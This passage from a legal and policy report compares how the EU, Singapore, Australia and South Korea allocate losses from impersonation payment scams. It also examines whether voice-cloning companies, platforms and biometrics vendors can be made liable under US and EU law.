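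| | Status | Who pays first | Who can recover from whom | Consumer in Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Agreed but not yet law, and unlikely to apply before late 2028 | Payer's bank | Payer's bank from the payee's bank, and in some cases from an online platform | Refund only if a bank failed in its fraud checks |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | The bank if it breached a duty, otherwise the phone company if it did | Whoever breached a duty first in that order bears the whole loss | No refund |
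| Australia | Act passed in February 2025, with duties starting sector by sector | Any bank, phone company or platform that breached its duties | Companies at fault share the loss | Compensation only if a company breached its duties |
| South Korea | Government plan announced in August 2025, which needs legislation | The financial firm, without fault | Left to the legislation | Probably a full or partial refund, if the plan becomes law |

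### When will the EU rules apply?

Since 2015, EU law has mostly limited refunds to unauthorized payments, so the consumer in Case D depends on her bank's goodwill or on more generous national rules. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would partly change this.

EU governments' ambassadors approved the deal on payment services reform on April 22, 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it by 50 votes to 2 on May 5 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The committee's chair then promised to recommend that Parliament adopt the Council's version without amendments,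 according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site for legal articles.

The regulation is not yet law. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), a payments specialist's blog post, the Council adopted its formal position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still has to vote at second reading. The discussion below uses the April 17 compromise text in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), whose article numbers may change.

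The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If the EU published it in mid-January 2027, banks would have to comply from about November 2028, and no data on its results could exist before then.

### What if the impostor poses as the bank?

The new text expressly treats the payment in Case C as unauthorized, even though the caller used the consumer's real code. Her bank would normally have to refund her by the end of the next business day and could hold her liable for at most €50. A log showing that the correct code was used would not by itself prove that she authorized the payment.

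Unlike in the US, a consumer who was grossly negligent with her code bears the whole loss. The text defines gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", the same phrase the British rules use, and lists facts to consider, including how new and complex the fraud was and whether the bank gave a specific warning. A good voice clone should therefore count in her favor. The bank must also invite her to explain what happened, and can't hold the lack of a recording of the call against her. European countries interpret gross negligence very differently, so the text encourages the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank regulators, to issue guidelines.

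The larger change concerns payments that consumers are tricked into making themselves. Suppose the caller claims to be from the bank's fraud desk and persuades the consumer to send €5,000 to a "safe" account. Article 59 requires her bank to refund the full amount if she notifies it without undue delay and reports the fraud to the police. The bank has 15 business days after receiving the police report to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent, but it has to prove this. Unlike the British rules, Article 59 sets no cap or excess.

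The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a summary of the agreement, describes a scammer who "pretends to be a PSP employee" (a PSP is a bank or other payment provider). But under Article 59, the consumer can get the refund only if the scammer also uses communication channels "attributed to" the consumer's own provider, such as its email address, phone number, website or app.

A criminal who makes the bank's real number appear on the victim's phone clearly meets this condition. If he calls from an unknown number, the bank can argue that he used none of its channels, however closely he imitates its staff. The text also covers fake copies of the bank's website or app, and the consumer could argue that a fake call center is similar. But the text covers no other kind of copy, so the bank has the better argument. Cloning a bank employee's voice therefore doesn't by itself entitle the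 victim to a refund.

If phone companies got better at blocking false caller IDs, criminals would have to call from ordinary numbers, and the people they still deceived could then lose their right to a refund.

### Does a cloned relative count?

Article 59 covers only impersonation of the consumer's own payment provider. It doesn't cover an impostor who uses AI to pose as a relative, or one who claims to be a police officer, a different bank or a regulator, as Fiona Philipp's caller did in Britain. The company in Case B can't use Article 59 either, because the article protects only consumers.

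According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Parliament's April 2024 version would have extended refunds to victims of people posing as any other relevant public or private entity. The Council did not propose this, and the agreed text leaves it out. Even Parliament's wording might not have helped in Case D, since "entity" is not a natural word for a daughter.

According to the agreed text, the limit exists because refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very expensive for banks, and might make customers less vigilant. Britain's first year of mandatory refunds produced little evidence that refunds make customers less vigilant.

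The first reason is stronger, but it doesn't explain why the regulation draws the line where it does. A bank can protect its own phone number and website, so it makes some sense for it to pay when criminals misuse them. But it depends on phone companies to stop someone from displaying its number on a stranger's phone. The bank can look for suspicious payments in both situations, which the regulation covers separately.

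Individual countries may be able to do more. Article 107 lets them grant more favorable refund rights for induced payments "as referred to in" Articles 57 and 59. A government could read this as permission to cover scams that use AI to impersonate relatives, or a bank could argue that it permits only better terms for the kinds of fraud those articles already cover. The government's reading fits better with the text's general statement that countries may adopt refund rules more favorable to payers.

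### Refunds for missed fraud checks

The payer in Case D could still get a refund because of how the banks handled the payment. Article 83 requires the payer's bank to check each payment for signs of fraud before sending it, and the payee's bank to check it before releasing the money. The checks must take account of the amount and known types of fraud. If the payer's bank can't show her that both banks made these checks, it has to refund her. It can then recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank was responsible.

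This rule helps her only if somebody skipped the check. Her claim would probably fail if a log showed that both banks' software had assessed the payment and found nothing wrong. The rule's value will depend largely on the technical standards that the European Banking Authority has to draft, since a check that almost never raises an alert would be of little use.

Article 65 applies when the check finds something. If the payer's bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. If it doesn't, the payer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank has the burden of proving that it complied. An unusual payment alone is not enough to justify suspicion. A €5,000 payment to a new payee might be innocent, but the bank would find it much harder to defend letting through the same payment to an account that another bank had reported for fraud.

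Once it has suspended an ordinary transfer, the bank must try to contact the payer and explain the risk. The consumer in Case D may insist that the payment is genuine, especially if the criminal has told her what to say. If the bank believes her and releases the money, it could argue that it complied with Article 65 because it did suspend the payment. A European customer could then lose her money much as Philipp did. The rule is stronger than the British contract law in Philipp's case because it lets a bank refuse the order if the bank still has good reason to suspect fraud, but it doesn't guarantee a refund when the bank makes the wrong decision.

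An instant transfer has to arrive within ten seconds, so the bank doesn't have to contact the payer and must decide from the data it already has.

The payee's bank has a weaker duty. It may return the money if it has good reason to suspect fraud, but it must do so only when the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". The high threshold is meant to discourage banks from closing or refusing accounts too readily. One large payment into a mule's newly opened account would probably not meet it.

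Even so, this is much stricter than the American rule in *Studco*. A European bank that ignored its own warnings would have to prove that they did not amount to clear evidence. It also couldn't avoid that burden by turning off its monitoring software, because banks are liable for failing to monitor payments.

These rules could also help a company in Case B. Articles 65 and 83 refer to the "payer", not the consumer, so their wording lets a business claim when its bank ignored good reasons for suspicion or can't show that the checks took place. Article 4A gives the company no such claim.

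Banks also have to compare the payee's name with the account number. The payer's bank must refund the payer if it fails to provide this check properly and the payment goes wrong as a result. It can recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank caused the failure. These provisions apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force, six months later than most of the rest. According to the European Parliament summary, banks will have to refuse a payment if the details don't match, but the compromise text keeps the payer's right to go ahead after a warning. In Case D the name might match anyway, if the criminal gave the mule's real name and said he was a lawyer.

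Two smaller rules could prevent some losses. When a customer raises her spending limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours. The same delay applies when someone activates the bank's app on a new device remotely. Customers can opt out, but the opt-out is delayed too, so an impostor can't immediately turn the protection off. The first rule would give the consumer in Case D a few hours to call her relative if the payment exceeded her limit. The second would slow down a criminal in Case C who tries to register his own phone.

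### Can European banks recover from platforms and phone companies?

Many scams begin with a fake advertisement or profile on an online platform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for it unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to remove it quickly. The new regulation also requires a platform to compensate the bank for the refund if fraudulent content that the platform knowingly left up leads to an unauthorized payment or an Article 59 impersonation.

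Suppose criminals publish a fake copy of a bank's website, and the bank reports it to the hosting company. Two weeks later the site is still online, and a customer who visits it sends €5,000 to a criminal. The bank refunds her and can then claim the €5,000 from the host. If the host had removed the site promptly, the bank would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the payee's bank. Either way, the customer gets her money back without having to sue a technology company. Banks must report fraudulent content they learn about, and their reports will help prove that the platform knew about it.

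This right covers only refunds under the articles on unauthorized payments and bank impersonation, so a bank that has to refund the consumer in Case D because it skipped a fraud check can't use it to recover from a platform. In most voice-clone cases, there may also be no illegal content to report. The criminal might have copied the relative's voice from an ordinary, lawful video and made his threats in a phone call that no platform hosted.

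Phone companies and messaging services have to take "appropriate organisational and technical measures" to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, including false caller IDs. They also have to warn customers about scams and set up channels for exchanging information with banks. But the regulation gives banks no right to recover refunds from these companies, so a bank would have to sue under national law.

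The duty on phone companies is less useful against cloned voices than against false numbers, because the measures must not involve general monitoring of the content of communications. A phone company therefore can't listen to everybody's calls to detect synthetic speech. Within five years after the regulation enters into force, the European Commission must review whether the duties on platforms and phone companies work and whether further measures are needed.

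### Singapore: a fixed order of responsibility

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since December 16, 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued it with the telecommunications regulator. The framework sets duties for banks and phone companies and a fixed order for deciding who pays. If the bank breached any of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the phone company breached a duty, the phone company bears the whole loss. If both complied, the customer bears it.

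The duties are specific enough to check against records. When someone activates a digital security token, for example, the bank has to wait 12 hours before allowing high-risk actions such as adding new payees. It must also send real-time alerts, provide a way to report fraud at any hour and let customers freeze their own accounts. Since June 2025, banks have also had to block or hold suspicious payments if the account held at least S$50,000 and more than half of the balance would leave within 24 hours.

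Suppose a criminal uses a fake website to steal a customer's login and takes S$40,000 of her S$60,000 in one afternoon. If the bank neither blocked nor held the payments that took her losses past half her balance, it has breached its duty. It can't reduce its share by arguing that the phone company also let through the text message that led her to the website. Assigning liability in a fixed order settles disputes faster than comparing each company's fault, but it can put the entire loss on a bank whose failure was no worse than the phone company's.

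The framework covers only scams in which the victim followed a phishing link and entered her login details on a fake website or app that impersonated a genuine organization. It excludes payments that the victim ordered herself, and cases in which she gave her details directly to the criminal by phone or text message, or in person. It therefore excludes Cases C and D.

In Case C the consumer may still have a claim under Singapore's separate guidelines on unauthorized payments, though she can lose it if she was reckless. In Case D she has no comparable protection. A phone company would not pay either, because its duties under the framework are about text messages. It must block messages with unapproved sender names and filter out known malicious links, but neither measure stops a cloned voice on a call.

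Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict a person's payments for up to 30 days at a time if the police reasonably believe that she will send money to a criminal. The order is meant as a last resort, for someone who will not listen to warnings. An order could protect the consumer in Case D if her family or her bank alerted the police quickly enough, but she has no right to compensation if they don't.

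The police recorded about S$1.1 billion in scam losses for 2024, nearly all of it from before the framework began. Police statistics measure how much victims lost but not how often banks and phone companies had to pay under the framework, so a change in the total would be weak evidence of whether the fixed order works.

### Australia: shared duties and shared liability

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which became law in February 2025, requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and respond to scams, and to report information about them. The government chose banks, phone companies and some digital services, including social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging, as the first industries. Penalties for the most serious breaches can exceed A$50 million.

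The Act gives victims no automatic refund. The consumer in Case D would complain to the companies involved and could then take the dispute to an ombudsman, which for banks is already the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. She could also sue for damages. To win, she would need to show that a company breached its duties and that the breach contributed to her loss. If more than one company was at fault, each might have to pay a share.

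Suppose she sent A$5,000 to an account that other banks had already reported, after a call from a number that the phone company should have blocked. The ombudsman might decide that her bank should pay A$3,500 and the phone company A$1,500. If every company had taken reasonable steps, she would bear the whole loss.

This spreads the loss more widely than the EU or Singapore does, and it can make a phone company that carried a fraudulent voice call bear part of it. It is also harder for the victim to use, because she doesn't know what the bank's software detected, which checks the phone company ran or when a platform received a complaint. Partly for this reason, consumer groups argued for British-style refunds, which would repay the victim first and let the companies settle their shares afterward.

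The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, and detailed industry codes then specify the requirements. The Treasury was still consulting on the designations and codes in late 2025, so the framework had no record of results in its first year. A victim's rights depend on whether the relevant duties had started when the scam happened.

Australia adopted its framework after the securities regulator, ASIC, found that the four largest banks had compensated customers for only 2% to 5% of their scam losses in the 2022 financial year, far below the rate among signatories of Britain's voluntary code. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before any of the Act's duties applied. Any later fall will therefore be difficult to attribute to those duties, for much the same reasons that the effect of Britain's refund requirement is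 uncertain.

### South Korea: a proposal for refunds without fault

In South Korea, "voice phishing" means fraud by phone or message, whether or not the criminal clones a voice. Reported losses reached about 855 billion won in 2024. In August 2025 the government said it would seek a law making financial firms compensate victims in whole or in part, even if the firms were not at fault. The announcement left the size of the refund, any exceptions and the split between the two banks to be set in the legislation.

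Under the existing special law on this kind of fraud, a victim can ask the payee's bank to freeze the criminal's account, and victims share whatever money remains in it. If a mule has already moved the consumer's 5 million won, she receives nothing through this process. If 2 million won remains and she is the only victim, she can recover that much. Two victims who lost equal amounts would normally split the 2 million won equally.

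The planned law would matter most in Case D, because victims of voice phishing typically order the payments themselves. A law that covered only unauthorized payments would leave out most of the people it was meant to help. Banks object that they would pay for crimes they could not prevent, and that people could collude with a supposed scammer to claim refunds. The objection about collusion is more serious without a fault requirement, because a bank can't defeat a false claim by showing that its controls were good. The bank would need access to police evidence, or at least time to investigate before paying.

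South Korean lawmakers could answer these objections with limits like Britain's, but each limit would leave some victims bearing part of the loss. Until a law takes effect, the government's announcement gives the consumer in Case D no right to a refund.

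## Can the makers of voice-cloning tools be made to pay?

None of the refund rules in the UK, the EU, Singapore or Australia requires the maker of a voice-cloning tool to contribute. A victim who wants money from the maker has to sue under general law, and no American court appears to have ordered such a company to repay a victim of payment fraud.

There may be two companies to sue, the tool developer that builds the cloning model and the tool provider that offers it to users. Users typically upload a recording to the provider's website, type some words and download the speech. ElevenLabs, one of the best-known firms, is both developer and provider. A bank that uses voice biometrics is in a different position, because it has a contract with the company that sells it protection against impostors. If that company's software accepts a clone, the bank can sue under the contract.

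The consumer in Case D has no contract with anyone who made the fake voice. Suppose she tries to recover her $5,000 from the provider or, failing that, the developer.

### How hard is it to clone a stranger?

Her claim depends heavily on what the provider did to prevent misuse. The main public evidence is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on the organization's behalf that researchers had tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. NBC Miami describes the results in more detail.

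| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The user ticks a box or makes a similar statement | No |
| Resemble AI | The user has to record the voice live | No, because testers could play a recording from a computer |
| Descript | The user has to record a specific consent statement | Mostly, though a clone made with another product might pass |

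ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone and Resemble AI charged $1, while the others were free. Four of the six companies required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. The test was small, but it shows that a working consent check was possible at the time. It does not show that any criminal used these products.

The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify again with law students from UCLA. According to the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify now asks users to read a script aloud, but it accepted a recording that did not match. The testers also entered a speech in which a panicked grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail by Zelle or wire and begs her grandmother not to tell her parents. The software read it out without a warning. This is almost exactly Case D, although the complaint presents one side's allegations.

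### Can the consumer identify the tool?

A victim seeking compensation needs evidence of which tool produced the voice, and few people record a call from a relative. Investigators had an easier task in January 2024, when a robocall used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to skip a primary election, because experts had access to copies of the call. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs' classifier, software that looks for signs of the company's technology, gave an 84% match after the security firm Pindrop had cleaned up the audio. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible.

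Without a recording, the consumer would probably depend on the police finding the criminal's computer or payment records. A provider could search its files for her relative's voice, but she would need some reason to suspect that provider before a judge ordered a search. Even if the search found the voice, the account used to clone it might lead only to a false name and a disposable email address.

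### Did the company owe her a duty of care?

In a negligence claim, the consumer has to show that the voice-cloning company owed her a duty to take reasonable care. American courts are reluctant to make a business responsible for what a criminal does to someone who is not its customer. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), South Carolina's supreme court refused to hold banks liable for carelessly issuing credit cards to an impostor in the victim's name, because the banks had no relationship with the victim. The consumer in Case D also has no relationship with the voice-cloning company.

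Her best reply is that the provider created the danger and could easily have reduced it. Brookman compares this to the Federal Trade Commission's case against Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account number without reasonable steps to verify that they controlled the account. The FTC won by arguing that this was an unfair business practice. Cloning any voice without checking for consent is similar, though voice clones have many more honest uses than checks drawn on a stranger's account. The FTC also relied on a statute that private individuals cannot sue under, so the case supports her argument only by analogy.

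Evidence that a company ignored warnings would help a victim who sues it. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify has known that a tick box is inadequate at least since the Consumer Reports test, when it did not answer the testers' questions. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED what they were doing to prevent scams, according to MLex's *US senator writes to AI voice-cloning companies about concerns over scams* (2026). The letters, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, describe criminals using clones of trusted voices to request money, so the four companies could not credibly call later scams of this kind unforeseeable.

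Warnings about a particular account would be much stronger evidence, for example if another victim had reported the criminal's account a week earlier and the provider had left it open. A Florida woman is making a comparable argument against Google, though over its phone service rather than a cloning tool. Boca Post's *Boca Raton Woman Files Lawsuit Against Google* reports that she was not a user of the service and accuses Google of negligence for failing to act on reports of impersonation calls.

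The case against a developer that only supplies the model is weaker, because it never sees the recording, the script or the user. The consumer would have to base the claim on an earlier decision, such as licensing the model to a provider that the developer knew had no consent check.

A fraud victim could also claim that the tool is a defective product. Victims of fake sexual images have made this claim against the makers of the chatbot Grok, and one suit calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to the ABA Journal. Whether software counts as a product is still contested in many states. Even if it does, a product claim faces the same objection about financial loss as a negligence claim.

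### Does the criminal's lie break the chain of causation?

The provider will argue that the criminal caused the loss. Someone else's deliberate crime often relieves a careless defendant of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that gives out room keys without asking for names cannot avoid liability for a theft by blaming the thief. The same reasoning could apply to a provider that lets anyone clone any voice, since impersonation is the obvious misuse.

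The consumer also has to show that the clone made a difference. Criminals were posing as grandchildren long before AI, and the provider could argue that she would have believed a human actor. Brookman quotes a Consumer Reports member who would have a good answer. She went to her bank for $5,000 after a call from her "grandson", and when a teller told her it was a scam, she did not believe the teller because she was sure of the voice.

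The provider can also argue that the criminal would have used a different tool. A judge might reject this argument because it would excuse every careless seller in a crowded market. But a consumer who must prove that a consent check would have prevented her loss still has to answer it.

### Why financial loss is the biggest legal obstacle

Even a consumer who proves all this will probably lose because of the economic loss rule. In most American states, a person who loses only money, with no injury or property damage, generally cannot recover it by suing a stranger for negligence. Product liability has a similar limit. The rule exists partly because financial harm can spread to an almost unlimited number of people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court used it to reject claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away, even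 though the leak was serious and the losses were foreseeable.

The $5,000 is almost certainly this kind of loss. The consumer sent the money voluntarily, and nobody damaged anything she owned. If the call had caused a heart attack, she could claim for the injury, but a court would probably still treat the payment as a separate financial loss. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as those between some professionals and the people who rely on them, but she had never heard of the provider.

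A claim that the provider aided and abetted the fraud would avoid the rule, since fraud is a deliberate wrong and financial loss is its normal result. She would then have to show that the provider knew about the fraud and substantially assisted it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by failing to remove its supporters. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting. Knowing that some customers are criminals is therefore unlikely to be enough. A provider that kept taking this criminal's money after receiving a report about him would be more likely to be liable.

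State consumer-protection laws offer another route because they largely address financial loss, though states differ on whether someone who bought nothing from the company can sue. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify's tick box and script are deceptive because they look like safeguards, but the consumer in Case D never saw them. The consumer's better argument is that offering the tool without a real check is unfair to people who cannot protect themselves. A state attorney general could make the same argument and ask for victims' money back, as New York is doing in its case against the company that operates Zelle.

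### Do the provider's terms or Section 230 protect it?

A provider's terms usually forbid deceptive clones, make the user responsible and limit the company's liability. They bind a defrauded consumer only if she agreed to them by opening an account and they are broad enough to cover her claim. She cannot easily sue under them either, because the ban on deceptive clones is a promise the user makes to the provider. The ban still helps her show that the provider foresaw the danger, especially if the provider did nothing to enforce it. Speechify, for example, prohibits misleading clones in its terms but also states there that it does not systematically review what users submit.

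If a voice-cloning provider rents its model from a developer, their contract may decide which of them pays any damages and which covers the legal costs.

The provider may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. It would argue that the criminal supplied both the voice sample and the words, and that the lie was in the words. Courts have often protected providers of neutral tools that users put to illegal purposes.

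The consumer would answer that the provider's own software produced the audio. Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. The Consumer Federation of America relies on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a website that made users choose among discriminatory housing preferences. It also cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which allowed a claim that the design of Snapchat's speed display encouraged dangerous driving. On this view, omitting a consent check is a design choice that a court can judge without treating the company as a publisher.

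The consumer has the stronger argument on Section 230, because a cloning service creates a new recording rather than storing what users upload, as an ordinary host does. But courts have not settled how the law applies to AI output, and the provider could use that uncertainty to prolong a case that is hardly worth bringing for $5,000.

### Which statutes apply to cloning tools?

Several newer laws mention cloned voices or AI-generated content directly. None gives the consumer in Case D a clear right to her money.

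| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who can use it | Effect in Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Mainly the person whose voice it is | The relative may have a claim |
| NO FAKES Act (federal) | Approved by a Senate committee, not law | The person whose voice it is | None yet |
| FTC impersonation rule | In force since April 2024 for fake businesses and government bodies | The FTC | Does not cover a fake relative |
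| EU AI Act, marking duties | Began to apply in August 2026 | Regulators | No right to compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | People with covered types of damage | Does not cover purely financial loss |

#### Laws that protect the voice's owner

Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act*, a person whose voice has been cloned can sue a company that makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable person's voice, if the company knows that the person did not authorize it. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* describes this as a new form of secondary liability, and Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* notes that it covers developers and platforms as well as users.

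The wording leaves a provider two defenses. A general cloning service can say that its main function is to produce speech in any voice, not in a particular person's. That defense is weaker for a product built around one person, such as the "Barack Obama voice simulator" that Speechify promoted, according to the Consumer Federation of America's complaint. A provider can also say that it did not know the speaker had refused, because the user ticked a box to confirm consent. The box does little to prevent misuse but may protect the provider in court, so the knowledge requirement gives providers a reason not to check whether the speaker agreed.

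The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide, making individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized digital replica of someone's voice or appearance (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, with a substitute text, on June 18, 2026 (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, presents it partly as a measure against scammers. But the right belongs to the person whose voice the criminal copied, so in Case D the relative would hold it, and the relative's loss may be small. To recover her $5,000 under the bill, a consumer would have to persuade a court to extend the law beyond its natural purpose.

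Two recent lawsuits also concern the use of a voice rather than money that someone lost after hearing it. In January 2026 the radio host David Greene sued Google, alleging that it had imitated his voice for an AI podcast feature, according to Media Confidential's *Former NPR Host Sues Google Over AI Voice* (2026). In May the law firm Loevy & Loevy (2026) filed a biometric-privacy complaint accusing ElevenLabs of training its models on people's voices without consent.

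Some states also punish digital forgery. Washington's law, for example, prohibits knowingly distributing a deceptive likeness with intent to defraud. The criminal in Case D fits that description, but few providers intend to defraud anyone, and the law exempts the kind of online services that Section 230 covers. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify should not qualify for that exemption.

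#### The FTC's retreat

Early in 2024, just after banning the impersonation of businesses and government bodies, the FTC proposed a rule that would have reached tool providers. *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals, which would have covered Case D. It also proposed making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation.

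Such a rule would have given the FTC a way to seek refunds. Brookman explains that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away the FTC's usual way of recovering victims' money in many cases. The agency can still ask a court for refunds, as well as penalties, when a company breaks a formal FTC rule.

Technology groups objected mainly to supplier liability. Trade associations warned that it would discourage companies from developing legitimate tools and oblige them to police misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported a ban on impersonating individuals but opposed a "reason to know" standard for supplier liability. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to pursue the supplier provision "at this time" and limited its January 2025 hearing to the ban on impersonating individuals (Federal Register, 2024). Work on that ban seems to have stalled as well, since a Consumer Reports petition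 from the summer of 2025, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, asked the agency to "recommence" it.

The FTC has since moved further away from supplier liability. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce unlimited fake product reviews. It canceled the order in December 2025, objecting to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports. Hogan Lovells explains that the agency rejected both of its earlier theories, that Rytr had supplied the means of deception and that its service was unfair. A case against a voice-cloning provider would need these theories. The agency could treat a provider that ignored reports of actual fraud differently, but the Speechify complaint, filed in July 2026, probably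 has a better chance with state attorneys general. None appears to have announced a case in response.

#### Europe's marking and product rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, though EU lawmakers planned a short extension for systems already on the market. Large companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

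A mark in the audio could help a victim identify the tool that made it, if she had a recording. During the call, a mark helps only if the phone company or the phone checks for it, and it may not survive the compression on an ordinary phone line. The Act also requires anyone who uses a tool to make a deepfake to disclose it, but criminals will not comply. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation.

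The Product Liability Directive, which governs products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, looks more promising at first. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, which should weaken the argument that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation.

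But the directive compensates only for death and personal injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself. A European consumer who developed a medically recognized psychological illness after the call might claim for that illness, but not for the €5,000. She would have to claim the money under national law, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI.

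### What if the criminal used an open-weight model?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained files, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. If the criminal in Case D did this, there may be no provider to sue. No company would have checked for consent, seen the script or kept a record of him, and none could have closed his account after a warning.

The consumer can then seek compensation only from the developer, which may be a university group or a few volunteers without much money. The developer may have included a watermark, but a user with modest skills can often remove the code that adds it. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Microsoft took down the code for its VibeVoice speech model in September 2025 after discovering misuse, but copies remained available elsewhere.

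The newer laws are also hard to apply to such developers. The ELVIS Act covers anyone who makes an "algorithm" or "software" available, but its tests of purpose and knowledge would protect most developers of general models. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The AI Act's marking duty does apply to open-source systems, but it will be hard to enforce against an anonymous developer abroad.

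Open-weight models also help commercial providers defend themselves. A provider can argue that a consent check would only have sent the criminal to a free download, so the lack of one caused no loss and adding one was not worth the cost. Claburn reports in The Register that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepts that open-source cloning software complicates the matter.

This defense is weaker than it looks. Brookman says that scammers in most of the cases he describes used commercially available tools instead of building their own. He was describing examples, not a representative sample, but it would be surprising if most criminals preferred installing software to using a $5 website. A provider that wraps an open-weight model in an easy app is also still a provider, and it can check consent, screen scripts and keep records whatever model it uses. (Whether making providers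 pay would reduce fraud is a separate question.)

### Can a bank recover from its voice-biometrics vendor?

Suppose that in Case A the bank relied on voice biometrics, the software accepted the clone, and a judge held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank has refunded the company $200,000 plus interest and wants the software vendor to reimburse it. There appears to be no public ruling on such a claim.

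The bank avoids most of the consumer's problems because it knows which software failed and has a contract with the seller. The economic loss rule allows the bank to sue under that contract but tends to confine it to the contract's terms, which vendors write to protect themselves. A typical software agreement promises that the product will work substantially as described, excludes indirect losses and caps damages at the fees for a set period. If the bank pays $60,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, it recovers at most $60,000 of a $200,000 loss, and a second theft that year might not increase the total it can recover.

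The vendor would also deny that its software was faulty. It never promised to stop every clone, and the bank chose the score a caller had to reach. The bank also accepted a $200,000 order on a voice match alone, despite the federal guidance on high-risk transactions.

A specific promise about performance would give the bank a much better claim. The promise should define the test, because results vary so much with the fakes used. For example, a contract could require the vendor to retest the software against current cloning tools every three months and tell the bank if the software accepts more than an agreed share of fakes. If the vendor concealed bad results, the bank might also have a fraud claim, which a cap on damages often does not limit.

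The company in Case A cannot enforce these promises unless the contract gives it rights. If the judge finds the procedure reasonable and leaves the company with the loss, the company would have to sue the vendor without a contract between them, and would face the same objection about financial loss as the consumer in Case D.

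## How does liability change what each party does?

A voice-biometrics vendor whose contract caps its damages at $60,000 has little financial reason to spend $100,000 on preventing a $200,000 theft, unless it fears losing customers. The rules on who pays for a fraud also determine which of the other parties to a payment gain by preventing it.

### The least-cost avoider

Most of the theory comes from the study of accidents. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* separates how liability rules affect the care people take from how they affect victims' compensation. Guido Calabresi, who focused on care, argued for placing the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. If that party pays, it will prevent the losses that cost less to prevent than to pay for, and it will accept the rest.

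*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) contrasts its preferred test for strict liability with Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. Under Hand's test, a defendant was careless if the precaution he skipped would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, so the judge has to estimate both figures. Under the strict liability test, the judge asks only which party was better placed to compare those figures and act on the answer. In *Patco*, the judges had to study risk scores and tokens. A rule that made Ocean Bank bear the loss would have left the bank to decide whether tokens were worth the money.

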